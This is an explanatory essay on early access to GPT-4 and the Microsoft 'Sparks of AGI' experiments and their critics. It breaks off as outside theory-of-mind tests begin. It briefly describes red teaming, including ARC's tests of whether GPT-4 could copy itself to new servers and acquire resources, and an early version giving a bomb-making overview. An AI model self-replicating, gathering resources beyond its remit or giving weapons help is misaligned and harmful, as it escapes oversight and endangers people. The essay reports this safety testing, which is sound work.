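# Early access to GPT-4 and how well insiders judged what it could do

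## GPT-4 before its release: the versions, the people who saw them and the terms of access

GPT-4 is a large language model, a computer program that writes text in reply to text. The American company OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it to the public on 14 March 2023. In the seven months between, OpenAI gave early access to some people outside the company, including researchers at Microsoft, more than 50 experts recruited to look for dangers, and a number of customers and invited specialists. Some thought GPT-4 would transform the economy, some thought it could help people make weapons, and a group at Microsoft thought it showed the first signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human mental abilities, but definitions differ, and the differences matter here.

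Hardly anyone else could check these opinions before the release. Afterwards anyone could try, and many researchers did. GPT-4 is therefore a fairly rare case in which insiders' conclusions about an unreleased system can be compared with what outsiders later found.

### How OpenAI made GPT-4

OpenAI trained the model in two stages. In the first, it learned to predict the next word of a text. In This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, the reporter David Kestenbaum compares this to a phone keyboard that suggests "late" after someone types "Sorry, I'm gonna be home". During training, the program receives a line of text with the last word missing, predicts it, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, according to whether it was right. It does this over an enormous quantity of text. To write something, the trained model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats.

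This stage produces the base model, which continues text. That is not the same as answering questions, and OpenAI notes in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a long safety document called a system card, that its expert testers found the base model hard to use.

The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors first write good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trains the model to imitate those answers. Contractors then rank several of the model's answers from best to worst, and OpenAI uses the rankings to train a second model that predicts how much a person would like an answer. GPT-4 produces answers, the second model scores them, and training adjusts GPT-4's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added another score to handle dangerous requests. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to sort answers into proper refusals, evasive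 answers, harmful content and harmless content, and training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering innocent ones.

Two versions from this second stage matter most. GPT-4-early is OpenAI's name for a version tuned to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures. GPT-4-launch, the March 2023 version, was trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's published examples, an early GPT-4 gave an overview of how to make a bomb but declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The later model refused the bomb request and answered the one about cigarettes.

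The extra training changed the model's behaviour much more than its knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the fully trained model 74.0%. People who tested what an early version knew therefore probably saw roughly what the public later got, while those who tested what it was willing to do saw something quite different. Even on knowledge, scores on some individual exams differed by more than ten points in either direction, though some exams had only 30 to 60 questions, so a few answers could make that difference. OpenAI also writes that the final version had a longer memory for text and, in some cases, solved problems better than the versions some testers had used.

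OpenAI disclosed very little else about GPT-4. The model is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and was trained on public internet data and licensed data, mostly from before September 2021. The company withheld details of the architecture, model size, hardware, amount of computing and make-up of the dataset, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore cannot look up whether a particular exam question or puzzle was in the training data, a problem that recurs in nearly every dispute about what early testers saw.

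### From August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the month training ended. In late August it also told some customers about a preview of a new model. One of them was Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video company Waymark, who describes the period in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. The model had a code name, and Labenz guessed that it was GPT-4. Microsoft's researchers saw a demonstration in September, and Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, says it first saw the model that month.

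None of these people had yet used ChatGPT as a public product, because OpenAI did not release it until November 2022. It ran on an older model, GPT-3.5, while work on GPT-4 continued. Khan Academy started building prototypes with GPT-4 in December. OpenAI ran its exam tests on dated copies of the model, or "snapshots". It used one from 16 December for a biology olympiad paper, one from 23 February 2023 for written answers and one from 1 March for most multiple-choice questions. On 10 March its staff ran a last round of internal adversarial tests on the launch version, and the company released it on 14 March.

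The end date is slightly unclear. A week after the release, Redmondmag's *Microsoft Previews GPT 4 AI Model on Azure OpenAI Service* (2023) described Microsoft as already using GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. Labenz calls the Bing chatbot a GPT-4 derivative with extra training for search. Some people outside the testing programmes had therefore probably used a model derived from GPT-4 before they knew its name.

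Testers compared GPT-4 with different models depending on when they tested it, which affects how large the improvement looks. For Labenz in September 2022, the best available model was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that customers used through a plain text box. The radio account of the Microsoft tests calls the older model "ChatGPT", which is imprecise because the tests began before ChatGPT was public. OpenAI's report compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. One of Labenz's first tests was whether GPT-4 could write a Waymark video script from instructions alone, without examples. It could, and nothing Labenz had tried before came close. Part of the gap that amazed Labenz had closed before GPT-4 was released to the public. By the time of the interview, two weeks after the release, the somewhat newer text-davinci-003 could also write such a script and ChatGPT nearly could.

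### Who had access, and on what terms

Microsoft had invested over a billion dollars in OpenAI. After the September demonstration, a limited number of Microsoft employees got access, all under non-disclosure agreements. Since they could not discuss the model with other colleagues, a small group met every Friday to share results. Their experiments became the report *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. A separate group worked under the company's Aether Committee. According to Microsoft's *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (2023), Aether's leadership and engineering teams had access that autumn to look for problems and wider effects on society.

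The outside experts did red teaming, a structured effort to find a system's flaws and dangers by attacking or stress-testing it. OpenAI wanted experts in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare, among other fields. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI’s red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of them for the *Financial Times*. The experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of the interviewees received about $100 an hour. Ten hours is little time to assess a system this general. OpenAI acknowledges that its selection favoured people with higher degrees or industry careers, mostly with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester.

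The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit concerned with whether humans can keep advanced AI under control, counted as part of the red team but had a narrower task. Its evaluation team, led by Beth Barnes and since renamed METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and other resources on its own. OpenAI gave ARC several versions of the model but not the final one, and did not let ARC fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a particular task).

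Preview customers used their early access to build products. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, approached Khan Academy before ChatGPT came out, saying they wanted their AI to pass standardised exams and were looking for partners. Khan Academy announced its GPT-4 tutor, Khanmigo, on the day GPT-4 was released (THE Journal, *Khan Academy Pilots GPT-4 Powered Tool Khanmigo for Teachers*, 2023). Such a customer knows its own field well but also has a stake in the model being good.

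The last group was made up of twenty experts from many disciplines. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who chaired the Aether Committee, invited them to try GPT-4 confidentially and write essays about it. He sent them case studies from his own explorations in education, science and medicine, and asked how the technology and its successors might contribute to human flourishing and how society might best guide it. The essays are decent evidence of what thoughtful people hoped for, but weaker evidence of what the model could do, because the writers started from examples Horvitz had selected.

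The groups overlapped. Labenz moved from the customer preview to the red team after asking OpenAI what it was doing about safety.

Early access commonly required secrecy. The Microsoft staff signed agreements, the invited experts had confidential access, and Sherwood News, writing about red teaming in general, reports that companies usually ask testers to sign. A tester under such an agreement cannot show a strange result to a sceptical friend. Testers such as Labenz and ARC also did not have the model's weights. Labenz used the web page that OpenAI offered its customers, and ARC's software exchanged text with a remote server, so they could see what the model wrote but not how it produced it. Labenz's version took only text and could handle about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, which Labenz estimated was equivalent to a 45-minute conversation.

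OpenAI told the testers little. Labenz never learned the model's specifications, how OpenAI had trained it, what the safety plans were or when it would launch. The Microsoft researchers did not know what was in the training data either, so they tried to invent tasks that it could not have contained.

The model kept changing during testing. Paul Röttger, who studies online hate speech, asked GPT-4 for material such as terrorist recruitment messages and reported the harmful answers. OpenAI worked on them, and Röttger tried again later, as Sifted describes. Lauren Kahn, who tested military uses, told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer over the months. Labenz used a model that refused basically nothing, while OpenAI describes GPT-4-early as prone to refuse innocent requests. Both accounts may be right, since "early GPT-4" probably covered more than one model.

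### Contamination, cherry-picking and elicitation

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, which means the model can score well without having the ability being tested. OpenAI checked for it by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each test question. If any string turned up, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated and recalculated the score without such questions. Using this method, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, had got into the training data by accident, and it dropped BIG-bench from its results. It also found that a quarter of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was contaminated, though removing those problems lowered the score only from 67.0% to 65.6%. OpenAI acknowledges that a search for exact strings can miss a question that appears in slightly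 different words.

Cherry-picking means showing selected striking outputs without saying how often the model produces them, as when someone publishes one good poem and leaves out nineteen bad ones. It isn't necessarily dishonest, and OpenAI openly states that it cherry-picked the examples in its system card to illustrate particular dangers. Those examples show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs.

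Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that people use to bring out what a model can do. For example, a model may get a sum wrong when asked only for the answer but get it right when told to work step by step. Barnes, in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, describes elicitation as most of her team's work. Because ARC had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, a person acted as its web browser and carried out its commands. Sometimes a person also chose the best of several outputs or corrected a hallucination, which is false or unsupported content stated as fact. This help makes sense for Barnes's purpose, which was to find an upper bound on what the model might do after better engineering. For other purposes, it would make the model look too capable, because testers may credit it with a human's work. Testers who do too little elicitation underrate a system. METR (2024) later ran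 experiments on software agents built from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate how much a modest amount of extra elicitation improves performance.

### Report, comparison, interpretation and forecast

Labenz told his interviewer that if GPT-4 could handle a whole doctor's appointment about as well as his own doctor, it was going to be a big deal. His remark combines a report of what the model did, a comparison with a doctor, and a forecast. Early testers often mixed these three kinds of claim, although each needs different evidence.

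Labenz reported that he asked the model for opening lines of children's stories, each exactly seven words long, and got them. A saved transcript is enough to confirm that this happened, but to find out whether it happens reliably, someone has to repeat the request many times on the same version and count the successes. Failure on a later version does not refute the original report. Testers working outside their own field may also be unable to tell whether what the model wrote was true.

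A comparison measures the model's work against that of people or other tools. The best test gives both sides the same tasks and doesn't tell the judges who did what. OpenAI ran such a test on 5,214 prompts from its users, and the judges preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of them. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, another version of the older model, the figure was 61.1%, so the choice of comparison model alone changed the result by about nine points. For dangerous uses, the relevant comparison is uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the means they already had, such as a search engine. A frightening answer shows no uplift if the person could easily have found the same facts without the model.

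Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft got GPT-4 to write code that drew a crude unicorn, and agreed with Kestenbaum that the model understood what a unicorn was in a "very real way". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, lost sleep over the model's answers but still would not say that it truly understands. They disagreed about what lay behind the model's output, not about the output itself. Changing the names, objects or order in a problem while keeping its logic could partly settle the question. A model that has grasped the logic should still succeed, while one that relies on remembered text should do worse. Studying the weights might also help, for those who have them. Some of the dispute would remain, because people mean different things by "understand".

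Within two weeks of getting access, Labenz told OpenAI that economic transformation seemed likely. Only later events can confirm a forecast like this, and they can refute it only if the forecaster has named a date and something to measure. Many early testers made predictions about GPT-4 and its successors together, and such a prediction can come true because of a much better model years later, even if the tester badly misjudged GPT-4.

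## Microsoft Research: the experiments behind "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

At least two of the Microsoft researchers who later called GPT-4 an early form of AGI had started out as sceptics. One of them, the mathematician Ronen Eldan, explained his doubts to This American Life with a story about his wife, a psychologist. The couple ran into a mathematics professor in Tel Aviv, who described some current work in terms she didn't understand. To amuse herself, she replied that he was basically looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. She happened to be exactly right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan was sure that language models did much the same thing, producing the right words for the context without understanding them, and that a long enough conversation would show this.

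Peter Lee, a former chair of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, had heard wild claims about AI before. He went into the September demonstration a little worried about how much money Microsoft was putting into the technology. Someone typed in a question from the AP Biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. GPT-4 picked the right answer and explained it with correct reasoning, using the word "because" to connect one fact to another. Lee had thought such programs only tracked correlations and could not possibly follow cause and effect, and he could not see how one had produced this explanation.

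The demonstration was weak evidence, because textbooks and revision guides contain many explanations of exam answers, and a program that has learned to predict such text should produce passages that read like explanations. But it was strange enough that people wanted to try the model themselves. In Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, Lee recalls moving from scepticism to "frustration, annoyance, maybe even fear".

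Eldan changed his mind more slowly, after days of talking with GPT-4 about advanced mathematics. He remembers trying to keep believing that the model understood nothing and thinking, "I'm kind of running out of ammo." He compared the feeling to an engineer's first sight of a working steam engine. He told the radio programme that GPT-4 was as intelligent as an above-average person in very many things, then partly retracted this, saying that perhaps he did not want to call it intelligent, but it could accomplish what an intelligent person can. Other people could test what GPT-4 can accomplish, but calling it intelligent also involves interpretation, and Eldan's private conversations give them little evidence to judge by.

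All 14 researchers came to similar conclusions, but this is much weaker evidence than if 14 independent witnesses had done so. The researchers met every Friday to show each other their latest surprises, and their agreements with the company kept them from showing a transcript to anyone elsewhere, such as a child psychologist.

### Why the team invented its own tasks

AI researchers normally measure a system with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the experiments, thought benchmarks had become nearly useless for GPT-4. He gave several reasons in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast recorded in the month of GPT-4's release.

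The first was contamination. The makers of BIG-bench, the public collection of test tasks that OpenAI had dropped, put a hidden code in its files to show whether a model had been trained on them. GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that it had been trained on all of BIG-bench, but the code could have come from only some of the files, and OpenAI reports only that parts of the collection got into the training data. Even partial contamination makes the scores suspect.

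Bubeck also worried about using tests written for people. GPT-4 easily passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and it beat every human user of the website that offered the Amazon interview. Bubeck said a headline saying GPT-4 was ready for a job at Amazon would be a little misleading. Interviewers assume that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, so they do not test for it, but GPT-4 began every session with no memory of the last one.

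Some tasks also have no single right answer. Suppose a benchmark asks for a positive film review and scores each response by its similarity to reviews by human writers. A model could write a better review than any of them and still get a low score because its review was so different.

Because GPT-4's training data was secret, the team made up questions that it thought nobody had ever put online, and followed up on the answers as an interviewer would. This was sensible, but the same people invented the tasks and judged the results, usually without setting a pass mark in advance and often without counting successes and failures. The team acknowledged in the paper's introduction that its approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation, as Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon, a critic, pointed out to the *New York Times*.

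A newly worded question can also have a familiar structure. A model that has read thousands of problems about trains leaving two stations may be able to solve one with a new story from those examples alone.

### A book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail

Bubeck asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable manner. An older model, given the same request, had suggested standing the bottle on a flat surface, balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat on a table or floor and arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, with some space between them to spread the weight. The laptop would go on the eggs, then the bottle on the laptop, and finally the nail on the bottle cap with its point upwards.

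"Like this is absolutely the right answer", Bubeck told the radio programme, and he said the answer was not online. Kestenbaum, the reporter, thought GPT-4 seemed to have formed an idea of what the words meant: eggs are round and fragile, books are flat, and things can rest on books.

The strange list of objects makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 copied a complete answer. The older model's failure also shows that a model could write fluently and still get the task wrong. But the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 worked out anything about these particular objects or assembled its answer from common advice, such as putting broad flat things at the bottom, spreading the load on anything fragile and leaving small things for last. The team could have tested this by choosing objects for which the usual advice fails.

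GPT-4's answer to the stacking question also may not have been entirely right. The *New York Times* quotes GPT-4 as writing that the laptop would "fit snugly within the boundaries of the book and the eggs", although most laptops are wider than most books. Neither account mentions anyone trying the stack with real eggs, or repeating the question to see how often GPT-4 suggested an unworkable arrangement.

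### The unicorn and the missing horn

Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ to test whether a model that handled only text could draw. The result persuaded him that it understood something. TikZ is a language for making figures in mathematical documents, in which the user types shapes and coordinates and a program turns them into a picture. Bubeck chose it because hardly anyone would use it to draw a unicorn. GPT-4's code produced an oval body, four rectangles for legs with little squares for hooves, a mane, and an oval head with a small yellow triangle on top. Bubeck says that the model did it "so beautifully". Kestenbaum thought the picture was not good but was unmistakably a unicorn.

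Bubeck's reaction makes more sense given the history of image recognition. Earlier neural networks could tell cats from dogs in photographs, but a change to the image too small to matter to a person could completely change their answer. Researchers took this as a sign that the networks had not really grasped the concept of a cat. GPT-4, by contrast, put the parts of a unicorn in roughly the right places, in a medium where Bubeck was "pretty sure" no unicorn existed to copy.

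Ece Kamar, a colleague, objected that the model had probably memorised a pink unicorn from somewhere. The team responded with the best-designed experiment in these early accounts. The researchers took GPT-4's code, deleted the part that drew the horn, and turned the unicorn to face the other way. When they gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4, told it that this was code for a unicorn without a horn, and asked it to add one, it put the horn on the head.

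Repeating the original code would have put the horn in the wrong place, and the new session had no record of the first drawing, so GPT-4 had to locate the head from the shapes and numbers it was given. That rules out the simple version of Kamar's objection. Kamar was surprised, because the model was supposed to know language and nothing about two-dimensional geometry.

The drawing does not prove that the model had a picture of a unicorn inside it, which was Kestenbaum's feeling when looking at it. A fairly crude rule would be enough to place the horn: find the smaller oval near the end of the larger one and put a triangle on top. Some people would call using such a rule a basic grasp of what a unicorn looks like, and others would not. More drawings could have shown how far the ability went. A team could ask for a horn on a unicorn lying on its back, or for thirty animals with unusual bodies,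 and have judges who do not know the request name what they see. In the podcast, Bubeck mentions further experiments that confirmed GPT-4 drew the unicorn by itself, but he does not describe them.

### The cat, the basket and the box

Lee's favourite test concerned theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, including when they are wrong. John and Mark are in a room with a cat, a basket and a box. John puts the cat in the basket and leaves for school. Mark moves the cat to the box and leaves for work. Later both come back, and the question is what everyone thinks.

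GPT-4 wrote that John thinks the cat is still in the basket, where he left it, and that Mark thinks it is in the box. It added that the cat thinks it is in the box because that is where it is, and that the box and the basket think nothing because they are not sentient. Earlier models had answered such questions badly.

Lee would not say that the model truly understood, but Bubeck went much further on the podcast, saying that GPT-4 had "a very sophisticated theory of mind". A recent paper had put ChatGPT's theory of mind at about the level of a seven-year-old's, and Bubeck said he could not really distinguish GPT-4's from an adult's. Part of his evidence was an argument at home in which he had not understood what his wife wanted. He described the situation to GPT-4 and learned something from its answer.

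Of the four experiments, this one does the least to rule out the possibility that the model learned the answer from similar stories. For decades, psychologists have told children stories in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and Kestenbaum calls this version kind of famous. Adding a cat and two new names does not make it an invented task like the one with nine eggs. A model could get John and Mark right because it had learned that, in such stories, the person who left believes the object is where they left it. The line about the box and basket is less likely to come straight from a textbook, though the question did ask about "everyone".

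One way to test the rival explanation is to change the story so that the familiar answer is wrong. If John watches through the window while Mark moves the cat to the box, John will expect to find it there. Outside researchers later tried changes of this kind. The example of the domestic argument isn't evidence either way, because plenty of good advice about quarrels has been published and Bubeck could not judge the advice blind.

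### Arithmetic and the failure to plan

Unlike the team's other tests, the arithmetic test had a success rate. GPT-4 often got problems such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 wrong when asked for the answer alone. When the researchers told it to go step by step and write down all the intermediate steps before giving the result, it was right 100% of the time for numbers between 1 and 40, and 90% of the time for numbers between 1 and 200.

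If the model gives the answer immediately, it has to choose the first digit of 41,170 before it has written anything else. If it writes the steps, it can put down 13,224 for the first product and 27,946 for the second, then refer back to both numbers when it adds. Bubeck said that even then it often skipped a step, as though the step were unnecessary.

GPT-4 could not plausibly have memorised whole problems, because four numbers between 1 and 200 can make well over a billion different ones, though it might have seen many of the individual products. For the most part, the test shows that GPT-4 could carry out a procedure of several steps fairly reliably when it wrote out the steps, but unreliably when it didn't.

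The team took the result as one sign of a general inability to plan. Bubeck's favourite example was a puzzle in which GPT-4 is given a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and has to change one digit so that the total changes by a specified amount. A person would try one digit after another and check the results, but GPT-4 just named a digit. If the choice was wrong, Bubeck said, the failure "becomes part of its truth". GPT-4 went on to justify the mistake because it was predicting each next word from text that now included it.

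The team also asked GPT-4 for a poem whose last sentence was grammatical and used the words of the first in reverse order. GPT-4 failed at this task, which requires thinking of the ending before committing to the beginning.

An early online review disputed the diagnosis in both cases. The reviewer thought GPT-4 struggled with sums perhaps more because it could not do any work outside the text on the page than because it could not plan. The reviewer also suggested that the model may have misread "reverse" in the poem task as a request for a contrast, which would explain the change from her smile to his voice. A model that cannot work off the page needs room to write, one that misreads an instruction needs a clearer instruction, and one that cannot plan may need a different design. Bubeck favoured the last view, at least in part. He suspected that training on next-word prediction might be fine,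 but that a system generating text needed some way to plan ahead and go back over its mistakes.

### What the team claimed in March 2023

Microsoft Research released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out. Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Eldan and colleagues (2023) wrote in the abstract that, given the breadth and depth of its abilities, it was reasonable to see GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. They wrote that it could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, and that on all these tasks it came "strikingly close to human-level performance".

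"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" says that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as early AGI, but elsewhere it makes a stronger claim. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's Researchers Find Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) quotes the report's central claim that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence". Readers who argued about the report were sometimes arguing about different sentences.

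In a passage quoted by The Decoder, the researchers said they were not claiming that GPT-4 was perfect, that it came close to doing anything a human can do, or that it had its own motives and goals. They acknowledged that one common definition of AGI requires a system to do anything a human can, and that some definitions also require motives and goals. They called GPT-4's patterns of intelligence "decidedly not human-like". Given these qualifications, The Decoder took the remaining claim to be that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than older models, which few people would have disputed.

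On the podcast, Bubeck distinguished between lowercase "agi" and uppercase "AGI". He thought GPT-4 qualified as agi because it could take up almost any topic, reason about it and use tools, but not as AGI because it had no memory between sessions and could not easily learn anything new. For example, a user who explained a piece of software to it one day would have to explain it again the next. Bubeck did not think general intelligence required a body. He also thought it was a mistake to require it to work in every possible environment or make the best possible decision, since people do neither.

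Bubeck also had a theory of how predicting words could have led to these abilities. Networks that learn to classify photographs develop edge detectors without being told to, because edges are part of the structure of images. Bubeck suggested that GPT-4's data was so large and varied that the only structure tying it together was intelligence. In a much smaller experiment at Microsoft, a network trained only on systems of equations with three variables could not solve systems with four or five, but a network trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia could. This result makes the theory more plausible by showing that varied text can help a network to generalise. It does little to explain how GPT-4 worked out how to stack the eggs, and Bubeck called the theory a reasonable hypothesis that might take decades to check.

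### The definition of intelligence and where it came from

The team chose what to test using a 1994 definition of intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The researchers organised much of the report around this list. They used coding and mathematics to test reasoning and abstract thought, and tasks involving games and software tools to test planning, problem solving and, to some extent, learning.

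By this standard GPT-4 had large gaps. The team itself reported that it failed at planning, and Bubeck named learning as one of the two fundamental things it lacked. The phrase "yet still incomplete" therefore refers to a good part of the definition. Since the definition doesn't weight the abilities it lists, whether GPT-4 was an early AGI or a very capable system of some other kind depends on how much weight one gives to the missing ones.

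Critics soon looked up the source cited in the footnote. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson had written the definition as part of a statement that 52 academics signed and the *Wall Street Journal* published in December 1994. It was a response to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book from that year that discussed race and IQ. In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna read out parts of the statement. Bender had at first hoped that the signatories were distancing themselves from the book, but they defended IQ testing as unbiased for native English speakers in America and asserted that the IQ curves of Black and Hispanic Americans centred lower than those of white Americans. Bender called this flat-out racism and was astonished that an AI paper would cite it. In *Linda Gottfredson*,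 a short note from the same month, Bjarnason (2023) connected the definition to Gottfredson with a link to the Southern Poverty Law Center's page about her.

The objection to the source is serious, but it does not change the unicorn's value as evidence, since the same list of abilities could be taken from elsewhere. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) raise a related, deeper objection to the method. They argue that "intelligence" both describes behaviour and approves of it, so any definition includes a choice about which behaviour is valuable. They also review long-standing criticisms of general intelligence in people, usually called *g*, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single underlying ability could explain this correlation, but so could other causes, and critics have complained for a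 century that the tests end up defining what they measure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that responses to the Microsoft report divided along much the same lines as this older debate.

### What Bubeck said aloud

Bubeck tended to make bolder claims in speech than the team made in print. Asked on the podcast for an example of GPT-4 outperforming people, Bubeck said "it is absolutely superhuman at coding". The paper's abstract claims only "strikingly close to human-level performance", though that claim covers many fields, not just coding.

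Bubeck's evidence was mixed. GPT-4 outperformed people in the mock interviews, but he had just explained why those interviews do not show that it could do the job. His other example was a well-known collection of film reviews, for which GPT-4 could propose analyses, such as grouping films by director to see which were the most popular. Doing that in seconds is useful, but Bubeck cited no comparison showing that GPT-4 does it better than a good analyst. He also put GPT-4's prose at the level of some of the best authors, while saying that he was judging it with a novice's eyes.

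Bubeck also said that a user could invent a piece of software, describe how it works, and have GPT-4 use it. But in one example in the report, the team gave the model functions that worked backwards, one for fetching a letter from a word and one for joining pieces of text, and GPT-4 used them as though they worked normally. In another example, it noticed the reversal and flagged it as an error. Kamar's description of the model's behaviour as "not always consistent" fits these results better than Bubeck's does.

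The team was open about many other failures. GPT-4 was terrible at tic-tac-toe. It told the researchers with complete confidence that Seattle's airport had a McDonald's near gate C2, when the restaurant was in another part of the airport. Bubeck said that the model still hallucinated a lot, was unfit for critical work, and could not produce new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that no human had proved. Lee called it "both smarter and dumber than any person you have ever met". But a listener who heard "absolutely superhuman" had no easy way of knowing which tasks the phrase applied to.

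Bubeck and Lee told the *New York Times* that they had not known what to call the system's behaviour, and chose "Sparks of AGI" because they hoped it would fire other researchers' imaginations. Bubeck announced the report on Twitter with the words "time to face it, the sparks of #AGI have been ignited", and gave talks titled "First Contact". The abstract in MIT CSAIL's *Hot Topics in Computing* has him discussing whether artificial INTELLIGENCE "has arrived". By May 2023, when the newspaper put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13 billion, the company was also setting up research groups to explore AGI, one of them under Bubeck. None of this makes the observations false, but it gives outsiders a reason to want more evidence than the researchers' word.

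### The first critics

Gary Marcus, a scientist and writer who had long criticised large language models, responded the day after the report appeared, calling it a press release "masquerading as science". He wrote that the claim of an early and incomplete AGI was so open to interpretation that one could ask whether a calculator or Siri counted too. More importantly, he complained that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so nobody outside the company could seriously test whether GPT-4 had reasoned its way to an answer or had been trained on something close to it. He also cited the computer scientist Ernie Davis's point that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training data, so a good new question might not stay new for long.

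The team had partly anticipated this objection and invented tasks because the training data was secret. The horn test and the sums with random-looking numbers give some evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorised whole answers, and readers can judge that evidence without seeing the data. So Marcus's statement that the core claim "literally cannot be tested" is too strong if he meant that no experiment can bear on it. But he was right about the stacking and cat problems, where the open question is how many similar problems were in the training data, which only OpenAI could find out.

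Outsiders also had no way to verify the claims, the *New York Times* reported, because the team had used an early version without the later safety training. Microsoft maintained that the public version was less powerful. If an outsider asked for the unicorn drawing in April 2023 and got a worse one, the team could reply that this was a different model, which might well have been true. A failure to reproduce the result therefore could not fully count against it unless OpenAI gave critics the old version.

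Bender's main scientific objection was a lack of construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bar exam is meant to test whether a person has the knowledge a lawyer needs. How well it does so is debatable, but nobody had shown that the same exam measures anything of interest in a language model. Bubeck had made a similar point about the Amazon interviews, but he thought that creative questions and long interaction could reveal intelligence, which "we recognize" when we see it. Bender thought researchers still had to say what intelligence is and why a test would detect it.

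Other academics were also uneasy about inferring an inner quality from behaviour. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Wired (*Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023) that the paper showed some interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims". The cognitive scientist Andrea Martin told The Register (2023) that there was very little evidence for a link between such behaviours and underlying traits. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, warned in the *New York Times* that everybody, including people who work in the field, treats complicated machines as if they were people. Bubeck had called this tendency "a big danger" on the podcast, and later in the same conversation said it was disappointing that GPT-4 forgot the good times he had had with it.

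The online reviewer who questioned the planning tests was also unimpressed by some of the successes. One of the first things Bubeck and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for was a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Bubeck found the result so impressive that he wondered what he was talking to. The reviewer pointed out that the proof is very old and must have appeared in the training data many times, so the model only had to put a known text into verse, which language models do easily. A harder request would have been a poem that does not rhyme. The reviewer thought the team seemed to have chosen several of the tasks from those that the previous generation of models already did best. Although the team put "special emphasis" on limitations and reported many of them, this does not make the showcase successes a fair sample of what the model can do.

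Readers of that review then argued about a proof that the team had marked as correct. The problem concerned a function g for which each number x has a partner y such that g(x) + g(y) is at most 2xy. At the crucial step, GPT-4 assumed that g(x) is greater than x² and asserted that g(y) must then be less than y², since otherwise the sum would exceed 2xy. One reader called this complete nonsense. Two others supplied the missing step. Because (x − y)² is never negative, x² + y² is at least 2xy. If g(x) is more than x² and g(y) is at least y², their sum is more than 2xy, which contradicts the choice of y.

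The step was therefore true, and the first reader withdrew the word "incorrect" and proposed "incomplete", but still suspected that GPT-4 was bluffing. It had left out the hardest part of the argument and muddled the symbols around it. When a student does that, a grader cannot tell whether the student knew the reason or only knew which conclusion was needed, and a friendly expert will fill the gap without noticing. As a better test, the reader suggested asking the model to "prove or provide a counterexample" and giving it each problem in two versions, one true and one made false by slightly altering an assumption.

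## Outside tests of what the Microsoft team claimed

After OpenAI released GPT-4, several groups of researchers ran tests much like the one that reader proposed. They took a task the model did well, changed a detail, and counted how often it still got the right answer. Most of what the Microsoft team had seen GPT-4 do held up, but some of the team's conclusions held only for familiar versions of a task. Because the researchers tested later versions of the model, their results are limited evidence about the one Microsoft used in 2022.

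### The cat in the glass chest

The Microsoft team claimed that GPT-4 has "a very advanced level of theory of mind". Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) complain in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* that this claim rested on 10 examples. One was presumably Peter Lee's story about the cat, the basket and the box.

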